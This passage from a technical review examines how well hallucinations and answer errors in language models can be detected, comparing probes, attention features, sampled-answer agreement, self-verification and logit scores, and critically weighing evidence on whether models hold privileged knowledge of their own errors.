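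The probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum, two sets of news summaries. The next best method, Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the source with attention to the new text, was five to eight points behind. A third test, ContraTales, consists of stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one, for example when a bald character goes for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 on this test with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter one. A method that counts overlapping words scored 0.66. If half the stories contain a contradiction, as the paired design suggests, flagging all of them would score 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest improvement.

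A probe trained on one set of news summaries lost little accuracy on the other, where its F1 was above 0.90, according to the AI company Baseten's summary of the work. The F1 of the word-overlap method fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when the researchers trained it on CNN/DailyMail and tested it on XSum.

These near-perfect scores may partly reflect how the data was made. A GPT-4.1 model wrote both the hallucinated news sentences, adding one invented detail to each, and the faithful ones, under different instructions. The probe could have learned to detect the effects of those instructions rather than hallucination, and the transfer test would not reveal this because both news sets were made the same way. *A Single Direction of Truth* acknowledges that such artifacts may inflate the results.

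The probe may also measure novelty. When the researchers ran it on a million stretches of ordinary text, very repetitive passages scored lowest. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden states of a small Gemma model while it wrote summaries. Pushing one way produced hallucinations in 86% of the summaries, and the other way reduced this to 35% but made 84% of them repetitive. A direction that separates new from repeated material would produce a similar pattern. It would also work well on news summaries, where an invented detail is by definition new, and less well on ContraTales, where the contradiction lies in the meaning.

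Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, tested an observer model on naturally occurring hallucinations. They used RAGTruth, whose answers come from six models, and computed attention with Llama 3 8B, which wrote none of them. For each answer token, they measured how much attention it received, how widely that attention was spread across the tokens it came from, and how widely the token spread its own attention. They trained a small network to label each token from these features.

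| Method, using Llama 3 8B | Question answering | Data to text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention features, unweighted | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.427 |
| Attention features, weighted by vector size | 0.556 | 0.552 | 0.445 |
| Llama fine-tuned to mark hallucinations | 0.597 | 0.504 | 0.416 |

These F1 scores are far below the probe's scores on news summaries, although the tasks are hard to compare because this one requires finding the exact tokens. Lookback Lens, the runner-up on the planted errors, scored almost zero on RAGTruth's summaries because it labeled almost no tokens as hallucinated. The attention features did better than fine-tuning on two of the three tasks, so an observer's attention carries some information about natural errors. But these features describe only how the answer's tokens attend to one another, so they don't test whether hallucinated text depends less on the source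 document.

Ogasa and Arase note that the observer could also be the model that wrote the text, but they tested only observers that had not written it, partly because two of the six writing models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are closed. The other four, three sizes of Llama 2 and a Mistral model, are open, so researchers could compute attention or gradients with both the writer and an observer for thousands of human-labeled answers.

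### Comparing sampled answers instead of probabilities

*UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) describes a system for Mu-SHROOM, the competition for marking hallucinated spans, that checks each answer against alternative answers to the same question. One version used alternatives from the model that wrote the original answer, and the other used alternatives from GPT-4o mini. Neither needs access to the models' probabilities. The system matches each token of the original answer with its closest counterpart in each alternative, takes the median similarity and flags tokens that score below a threshold. If most alternatives have "Canberra" where the original has "Sydney", the similarity at that position will be low.

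The table gives the overlap (IoU) with the human annotations. The ten languages are those with labeled examples that the researchers could use to set the threshold.

| Method | Ten languages with labeled examples | Four languages without |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every character | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Alternatives from the generating model | 40.9% | 28.1% |
| Alternatives from GPT-4o mini | 46.9% | 41.5% |
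| GPT-4o mini asked to mark the errors | 51.7% | 49.9% |

GPT-4o mini's alternatives did better than the generating model's in every one of the ten languages except Chinese. The generating model's alternatives were hardly better than marking everything. This would happen if many of the errors were misconceptions that a model repeats in every sample.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a second model, because GPT-4o mini was also stronger than the generating models, most of which were small. It also supplied about 120 alternatives per answer, compared with typically about 30 from the generating model, though Wastl and colleagues found that the method remained stable with as few as five. Using the generating model's alternatives usually worked better than asking GPT-4o mini to mark the errors when the generating model had more than eight billion parameters, and generally worked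 worse when it was smaller. Some of these groups contained fewer than thirty answers, but the pattern suggests that a model's own samples become more useful as the model becomes more capable.

Savelli, Koudounas and Giobergia (2025), in *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, combined word-level probabilities with a test of whether one text implies another, and used a larger model for validation. They designed the method this way so that it would not depend on the model that wrote the answer.

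The competition's predecessor made it easier for entrants to use the generating models by supplying details of them in one track. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) concludes that access to the models' parameters "was of limited help". However, few teams tried methods specific to those models, so the result is limited evidence about what the parameters could reveal.

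## Does a model hold information about its own errors that other models lack?

Privileged knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that nobody can recover from other models. Many of the observers in the previous section were stronger than the models they checked, so their success doesn't show whether the generating model's internals contain such knowledge. If they do, a detector benefits from access to the model that wrote the text; otherwise, a good open model will work just as well.

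### Two probes for one question

According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues set the standard for tests of this kind: a model must predict its own outputs better than an equally informed outside model can. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, apply the same standard to correctness, using probes. Suppose the target, the model whose errors are under study, is a Llama model, and the observer is a Qwen model of similar size. The test has four steps:

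1. The target answers several thousand questions, and a script marks each answer right or wrong.
2. Both models process each question without an answer, and the researchers save the hidden states at its last token.
3. The researchers train a self-probe on the target's hidden states and an external probe on the observer's. Both learn to predict whether the target answers correctly.
4. They compare the two AUROCs on questions left out of the training.

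The premium gap is the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best external probe. The hidden states of the target and observer models both contain public information, such as the topic of the question and how obscure its names are. The target's may also contain private information, such as whether it has retrieved a relevant fact. If the two models represent public information equally well, only private information can produce a gap. Using a stronger observer can hide a real gap, while using a weaker one can create a false gap, so the fairest design uses each model as both target and observer.

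The probes don't receive the answer because a detector that has both question and answer can succeed by judging whether they fit together. That is closer to reading comprehension than to measuring the model's internal state, as *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) explains.

### Stronger models are better predictors

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found that models did not consistently predict their own correctness better than other models did. They fine-tuned whole language models, rather than attaching a small probe, to output the probability that a target model answers correctly. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B each predicted both models' results on MMLU, with and without the target's answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

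| Target | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the predictors had the answer, Qwen did better on both targets. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%.

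Removing the answer eliminates most of this advantage, and the two models then did about equally well. The paper emphasizes accuracy, with Qwen predicting Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy and Llama predicting its own with 77.6%. But always predicting "correct" would be right about 78% of the time, so these accuracies are not very informative. The AUROCs are more useful, and they are consistent with a small advantage for self-prediction. Without answers, the two models averaged 0.755 when predicting themselves and 0.743 when predicting each other. The corresponding averages were 0.729 and 0.720 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.738 and 0.733 for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. All three differences favor self-prediction, but the tests used about 3,500 questions each, and chance could easily produce differences this small.

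Fine-tuning might also have erased private information, so Xiao and colleagues tested five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters without further training. Each model predicted whether its own answers and those of the other four were correct. The mean AUROC was 0.685 for self-prediction and 0.694 for cross-prediction. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor for all five models, and its lowest AUROC, 0.794, was for its own answers.

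Training on the records of many models helped much more. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3 8B on the results of eight models and other versions on the results of one model each. The eight-model version had an average AUROC of 0.866 on MMLU, compared with 0.825 for the single-model versions. It even predicted Qwen3 8B's own results better than the version trained only on those results (0.867 versus 0.835). Part of this gain may come from having eight times as many training examples.

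### What the question alone gives away

Probes can also succeed without any information about the target model. Seo and colleagues tested this with a text embedder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The embedder has only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. A classifier trained on its output for each question predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

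Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts that make this possible. Llama answers nearly everything correctly in some subject areas and almost nothing in others, so the topic helps predict whether an answer is correct. The form of the question also helps, because a model can guess when there are only two options. A classifier can also learn which kinds of questions tend to have incomplete reference answers. For example, if the reference for Daniel Bernoulli's field is only "physics", a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong.

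The researchers then removed some shortcuts by excluding questions with two options, using different subject areas for training and testing, or doing both. The table compares the embedder with a probe on Llama's hidden states.

| Dataset | Change | Embedder, before and after | Llama probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | new subject areas | 0.826 to 0.576 | 0.888 to 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | no two-option questions | 0.701 to 0.554 | 0.806 to 0.732 |
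| Mintaka | both | 0.667 to 0.616 | 0.771 to 0.728 |
| Explain (long answers) | new subject areas | 0.694 to 0.619 | 0.847 to 0.686 |

Much of the probe's original score came from shortcuts, but the probe still outscored the embedder. Its lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel and from 0.10 to 0.18 on HotpotQA, and shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain. Ashuach and colleagues overstate this study's findings when they cite it as evidence that external models can match a model's own representations.

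The remaining lead doesn't prove that Llama has privileged knowledge either, because a tiny embedder is a weak substitute for another language model. For example, Llama's hidden states may reflect how well known a person is, which any model of similar size could also represent.

Seo and colleagues also found a useful signal in Llama's output probabilities. They told Llama to answer in one word and scored its confidence in the first token. On the changed versions of the three short-answer datasets, this score had AUROCs of 0.731 to 0.755, slightly better than the probe. Its AUROC also varied less than the probe's between the original and changed datasets, presumably because a simple confidence score contains little information about the topic.

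### Errors that look like correct recall

A target model's hidden states can reveal an error only if they differ from those behind a correct answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that the two hardly differ when the error comes from a strong association in the training data, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The states should differ when the prompt names someone the model has no information about.

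To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual prompts. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classified an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows the AUROC of several signals for separating each kind of error from correct answers. The first three rows are trained probes.

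| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The associated errors matter because they concern subjects that people ask about. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 1% of its answers about the least popular. It was also harder to teach Llama to decline the questions that cause them. After fine-tuning to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% when the same training was done for associated errors.

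Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from the definition of associated errors, which selects them because they depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same similarity when they disturbed the hidden states directly. The best probe still did better than guessing. The main limitation is that the study included no second model. It shows that a target model's hidden states often fail to reveal an associated error, but not whether another model's hidden states would do better or worse.

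### How agreement between models hides a gap

Ashuach and colleagues made the comparison directly with three models of similar size (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B). Each served as a target and as an observer for the other two, and an embedding model with eight billion parameters was an additional observer. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its supporting passages), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers trained a linear probe at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs over those layers.

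On the full test sets, external probes matched self-probes in mathematics. On factual questions, they matched for two of the three models, while the third, Gemma, had a self-probe with a small but significant advantage. Gemma's hidden states were unusually good at predicting the other models' correctness too, so this advantage may come from representing public information better.

Ashuach and colleagues then noticed that these results were ambiguous because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them agreed in correctness, meaning that both were right or both were wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The following example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the target and the observer each answer half of 100 questions correctly:

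| | Observer right | Observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 40 | 10 |
| Target wrong | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the external probe predicts perfectly when the observer will be right, but uses no information about the target. If it predicts that the target will be right whenever the observer is and wrong whenever the observer is wrong, it will be correct on 80 of the 100 questions, and its AUROC will also be 0.80. The published differences imply that the real self-probes scored roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets. An observer's information about itself could therefore make up for having none about the target, and the full test set would then show no gap even if both models had privileged knowledge.

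The same external probe would be wrong on all 20 questions where the models disagree. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on these questions alone. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because the target is right exactly when the observer is wrong, so an external probe could learn to reverse the observer's signal.

On factual questions, the self-probes now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with a significant premium gap of about 5%. The result also held for probes with a hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear patterns. In mathematics, neither type of probe showed a gap.

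The gap on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15 and then grew. This pattern is consistent with the gap coming from fact retrieval, since models store different facts. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a math problem depends mainly on its structure, which any model can represent.

### A small gap on hard questions

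The 5% is not a difference in AUROC or accuracy. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

(self − external) / (1 − external)

If the external probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the result is 5%. Ashuach and colleagues report the raw differences in AUROC for an additional experiment that included a larger observer. For the three original models on factual questions, these differences range from 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers, and from 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer.

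The same figures imply that the self-probes' layer-averaged AUROCs on these questions were only about 0.50 to 0.58, compared with about 0.48 to 0.56 for the best external probes. Even a probe with access to the target's hidden states could barely predict whether the target was right. Privileged knowledge, as measured here, is statistically detectable but too weak to determine which of two disagreeing models is right.

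The gap also combines two effects. The target's private information helps the self-probe, while the observer's information about its own correctness hurts the external probe because it now favors the wrong prediction. Both effects require signals specific to one model, so the gap is evidence that such signals exist. But it does not measure how much a detector would gain from the target's internals in ordinary use. On the full test sets, that gain was close to zero for two of the three models.

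Questions on which models disagree tend to be hard, and this difficulty might favor self-probes even if a model has no special information about its own errors. Ashuach and colleagues reject this explanation because difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas external probes lost more. But both kinds fell by roughly 0.2, and the external probes lost only a few hundredths more.

Labeling errors are another concern. The script marked a factual answer correct if it contained an accepted answer, so two models could give the same answer in different words and receive different labels. Selecting only the questions where the labels disagree makes such cases a larger share of the data. If 3% of each model's labels were wrong at random, about a quarter of the apparent disagreements would be false. A self-probe might then gain an advantage by predicting how the target words its answers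 rather than whether they are true.

When an additional experiment included the larger Qwen3 32B as an observer, the gap remained significant in seven of the nine factual combinations. When Qwen3 32B was the target, its self-probe had a significant layer-averaged lead of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka or in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues report that both leads also held at the best layer, but their table marks only the HotpotQA lead as significant there. The experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to very small models, but a 32-billion-parameter model is still far smaller than leading systems.

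The researchers also tested how much of the correctness signal comes from a question's topic. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the target model only this list, and trained probes to predict whether it had answered the original question correctly. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54%, 75% and 74% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On GSM1K, they did no better than chance.

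### After the answer has begun

A probe applied to the question gives the same score to every answer the target might write. It can estimate how likely the target is to succeed, but it can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one. This matters most in mathematics, where the models wrote solutions of up to 2,048 tokens after the probe took its measurement. The lack of a gap in mathematics may therefore mean only that most errors had not yet occurred when the measurement was taken.

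*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports the possibility that a model holds information about its own errors that other models lack. The study examined a model's hidden states early in its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. In comparisons between different questions, these states added little to simple predictors such as length, token confidence and question difficulty. But they still helped to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The reported comparison doesn't involve a second model, so other models may have this information too.

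Two studies compared how well models detect errors in finished text, and neither found a clear advantage for the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and tested each probe on text written by the other models. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the model's own text, so the probes mostly used signals that different models share. Even this small difference may not come from information that only the writing model has, because each probe was trained on its own model's text and may have adapted to its style.

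Gupta and Buscaldi removed the advantage of greater ability by using a weaker observer, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), to find the tokens where hallucinations begin in answers by Mistral 7B. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.005 for guessing. A conditional random field (CRF) is an added layer that enforces a valid order of labels.

| Classifier | Mistral's hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
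|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller observer did better with three of the five classifiers and worse with the two simplest. The test set contained only 57 starting tokens and the researchers trained each classifier once, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that an observer can detect a model's errors nearly as well as the model itself, even if the observer isn't the stronger of the two. Repeating Ashuach and colleagues' test with probes on finished answers would show whether the model still has any private information once both models have processed the text.

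### Predicting behavior instead of correctness

Models might also have privileged knowledge of their behavior more generally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether models have such knowledge about what causes their responses. In one example, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. They used thousands of such experiments to build yes-or-no questions about whether an edit to a prompt would change a particular behavior. The answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15.

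They then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer these questions, both about themselves and about each other. For each target model, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target, the other model did as well as the target itself. All four trained predictors matched or approached Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation and the proposed edit.

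An earlier study by Belinda Li and others did find privileged access in the same pair of models, using a narrower task in which the models predicted whether removing a planted hint would change their answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that their own experiment requires more training data because it covers a wider variety of behaviors. A model may have to learn the target's general behavior before private information can improve its predictions.

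Other recent studies of behavior also disagree. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a predictor's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used records of their past behavior to predict what they would do on new tests, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the results, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 used the same records. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in every model family tested, a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by models from other families, including stronger models.

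All these experiments measure what a model can put into its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines privileged access in similar terms, as an advantage that appears when researchers use a model to interpret itself. A probe reads information directly from the hidden states, so the model doesn't have to put that information into its output. The lack of an advantage in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment is therefore compatible with the small gap that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions.

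## Can a model report its own errors when asked?

A chatbot's users can't train a probe on its hidden states, but they can ask it whether its last answer was right. The response depends on three things: whether the model's activations hold a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, whether the model can report that signal, for instance by calling an answer doubtful, and whether it can use the signal to replace a wrong answer with a right one. A model may have some of these without the others. For example, a probe may detect an error in an answer that the model confirms when asked, or a model may call its answer wrong and then give another wrong answer.

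### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model to flag its own errors is to ask for its confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase from a fixed scale. This works with any interface that returns text. In Gabriel and Wang's trivia tests, stated confidence was a weaker signal of error than the first token's entropy.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model a question with the model's own answer, asked whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability of the token "True". This score, P(True), differs from the probability of the answer itself. A model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 while writing it, then give "True" only 0.60 when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Computing P(True) requires access to token probabilities, but it can rank answers even when the model would reply "True" to all of them.

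A user can also ask the model to check its text and reply yes or no. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes a version with three replies, scored as 0 for "incorrect", 0.5 for "uncertain" and 1 for "correct". Such replies are easy to read, but they leave the user little or no choice of threshold.

A second look could help even though the same weights produce both the answer and the check, because the two tasks differ. The model has to retrieve a name from the question alone when it answers, but it processes the question and the name together when it checks. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this with recall and recognition in people, who may fail to remember a name but still recognize that a suggested one is wrong.

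### An error signal just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 questions from TriviaQA:

1. The model wrote a short answer, always taking the most probable token, and chose one of ten confidence phrases between "No chance" and "Almost certain".
2. A new prompt showed the question and the answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to verify the answer with "Y" or "N".
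3. A last prompt added this verdict and asked what the correct answer was.

The researchers recorded the hidden states at the line break in step 2. These states can depend on the question and the answer but not on the instruction to verify, which comes later.

Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It then replied "Y" to 98% of its right answers and to 68% of its wrong ones, so it flagged about a third of its errors, and roughly 84% of its flags were right. Its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.76. However, the stated values were closer to the true success rates, with an average gap of 0.13 compared with 0.20 for the token probabilities.

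Most of the paper's analysis covers what predicts the model's verdict, "Y" or "N", regardless of whether that verdict is right. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the verdict.

| Predictor of the verdict | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.665 | 0.530 |
| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Both combined* | 0.908 | 0.715 |
| Probe on the line break | 0.986 | 0.958 |

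*For all answers, this predictor also includes whether the answer was correct.

Adding stated confidence to a predictor that used only log-probability raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.832. The activations add information beyond stated confidence, especially among the wrong answers, where the probe separates the errors that Gemma will flag from those it will endorse. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.564, so the probe isn't relying on surface features. With the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.961 on all answers and 0.917 on wrong ones.

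The probe result from Kumaran and colleagues shows that the model's verdict is largely settled before the instruction to verify appears. Their comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the activations contain more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct, and a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would also endorse 68% of the wrong answers.

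The paper also slightly overstates its theoretical argument that token probabilities alone could never reveal an error, because the chosen answer is always the most probable one. The probabilities can't favor a different answer, but they can still show that the chosen one is doubtful. In the earlier example with two close candidates, "Sydney" ranks first with a probability of 0.48, which makes it more likely wrong than right.

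A further experiment tested whether the model uses the signal at the line break. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which nearly abolished the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The separation between the two groups fell from 1.17 standard deviations to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of the loss. Yet erasing that state in an otherwise normal run made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information. Restoring the states at two later positions had no effect, even though a probe could read the verdict there too, so the model does not necessarily use every signal that a probe can read.

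Gemma was much better at rejecting errors it hadn't made. In a test with 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. The prompt attributed the answers to a "candidate", so Gemma probably didn't accept its own answers simply because they were its own. A more likely explanation is that Gemma's own errors occur on questions where it lacks the right answer, while GPT-4o's wrong answers accompanied every question, including the many that Gemma could answer. Tests that use planted errors will therefore tend to overstate how well a model finds its own errors.

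### Checking sentences with and without reasoning

This problem affects *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* by Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025). They started from 26,803 sentences that each express a known fact, such as that the musician Paul Mounsey comes from Scotland. A model paraphrased each sentence, then wrote a false version by changing one keyword, such as "Scotland" to "Ireland". The same model then classified each sentence as containing misinformation or not, either directly or after reasoning step by step.

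The table shows how many false sentences each model caught. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published scores, assuming equal numbers of true and false sentences. Llama's rates are ranges because its published precision and accuracy imply different values.

| Model | Caught, direct reply | Caught, with reasoning | False alarms, direct reply | False alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
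| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 9–15% | 8–11% |

Reasoning made the two GPT models more likely to flag sentences of both kinds, but it also made them more accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall accuracy rose from 59.0% to 73.5%. In the paper's example, the model first writes that Mounsey is a Scottish musician and can then use that sentence to reach its verdict. Reasoning before a verdict helps by bringing stored facts into the text, whereas reasoning before an answer can hide uncertainty in the answer's own token probabilities, as Cheng and colleagues found.

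The method depends on the model having those facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues divided the sentences into 20 groups by the Wikipedia page views of the things they mention, and found a correlation of 0.57 between page views and detection rate.

The model wrote the false sentences on request, so they may not resemble the errors it makes spontaneously. Kadotani and colleagues tested this by hiding the changed keyword and letting the model fill the gap. It produced the same false word in 3.17% of cases, about four times the chance rate of 0.775%. The researchers take this as evidence that their sentences reproduce real hallucinations. But the low rate also means that the model would rarely have made these particular errors unprompted, so the experiment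 is better evidence about fact-checking than about self-detection.

### Self-questioning compared with logits

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compared P(True) with scores computed from the logits of the original answer. Their own score, spilled energy, uses two neighboring positions. If z_t(c) is the logit of the token c written at position t, then

spilled energy = z_t(c) − log Σ_j exp(z_{t+1}(j))

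The second term is the general level of the logits at the next position. Minut and colleagues treat a token's logit as a score for the whole text up to that token. They argue that, by the chain rule of probability, the level at the next position should equal that score, so a difference between the two reveals an inconsistency in the model.

But the two terms don't have to be equal. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a model with perfect probabilities could have any amount of spilled energy. The score's usefulness therefore has to be tested empirically.

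The table shows AUROCs averaged over nine datasets that cover trivia, mathematics, sentiment and other tasks. The instruct versions have additional training to follow instructions. The probes take the hidden states at the answer's tokens as input. Their scores are averages over probes trained on each of the nine datasets.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
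|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.549 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.559 |
| Logit of the answer | 0.569 | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.634 |
| Probes | 0.628 | 0.642 | 0.621 | 0.656 |
| Spilled energy | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.775 |

P(True) was barely better than guessing on each of the four models. The plain logit did slightly better than P(True) on three of them, and spilled energy did much better on all four.

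Some of the individual results behind the averages are strange. With Mistral Instruct, the logit scored 0.22 on film-review sentiment, so it ranked right and wrong answers in reverse. With the base version of Llama, spilled energy scored 0.9997 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A score that close to perfect suggests the wrong answers differed from the right ones in some simple way, such as their format.

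Spilled energy also relies on a language model to first locate the tokens that contain the answer. Minut and colleagues report that this step improves detection by about 24%. Without it, the average AUROC would be 0.49 if they mean percentage points, or 0.59 if they mean a relative improvement. When the score is applied to whole sentences, it produces false alarms on punctuation and on the first words of sentences, much as token entropy does.

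In Bouchard and Chauhan's question-answering tests, scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers also consistently outperformed language models acting as judges. How badly self-questioning performs seems to depend on the prompt and the test, since models of similar size were clearly better at predicting their own correctness in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, even without extra training.

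### Combining self-judgment with internal features

A model's poor judgment of its own answer can still be useful if a detector can estimate when that judgment is right. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LaaB, a method based on this idea. The model answers a question, then replies "Yes" or "No" to a second prompt about whether the answer is factual. LaaB treats this reply as another statement that may be false. One detector uses the model's internal features for the answer to estimate whether the answer is right, and another uses the features for the reply to estimate whether the reply is right.

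The two estimates are related because a "Yes" is right only if the answer is right, and a "No" is right only if the answer is wrong. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" and then says "Yes", and the second detector estimates an 80% chance that this "Yes" is wrong. The answer then also has an 80% chance of being wrong. If the model had said "No" with the same 80% chance of error, the answer would have an 80% chance of being right.

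During training, LaaB penalizes the two detectors for disagreeing after this conversion. After training, it uses only the detector for the answer, so the model doesn't have to judge anything. The table gives macro-F1, in percent, averaged over four question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is the probe on hidden states that did well in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

| Model | Self-judgment | SAPLMA | SAPLMA with LaaB |
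|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.3 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.9 |

Self-judgment did much better in the two larger models, while the probe's performance hardly changed with model size. On Llama 3.1 70B, asking the model gave an accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 79.7% for the probe.

Much of the probe's advantage comes from training on labeled answers from the dataset it is tested on. When Mi and colleagues trained it on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, its average macro-F1 for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.9 to 65.8, only 4.6 points above self-judgment. On MMLU, it scored 56.2, below self-judgment's 57.3. LaaB helped more in this setting, adding 3.2 points on average instead of 1.3. Self-judgment needs no training data, which may make it a useful guide on unfamiliar questions. However,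 part of LaaB's gain may come from training any two detectors to agree. Pairing two detectors that both use the answer's features would show how much self-judgment contributes.

### Finding an error without fixing it

A model that flags an error must still produce a better answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five large models answer questions and then reconsider their answers. One test, MalAlgoQA, has 709 mathematics items, each with a question, a selected answer and four possible explanations. The model must choose the explanation that matches the answer. The second prompt presented the model's earlier choice as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree.

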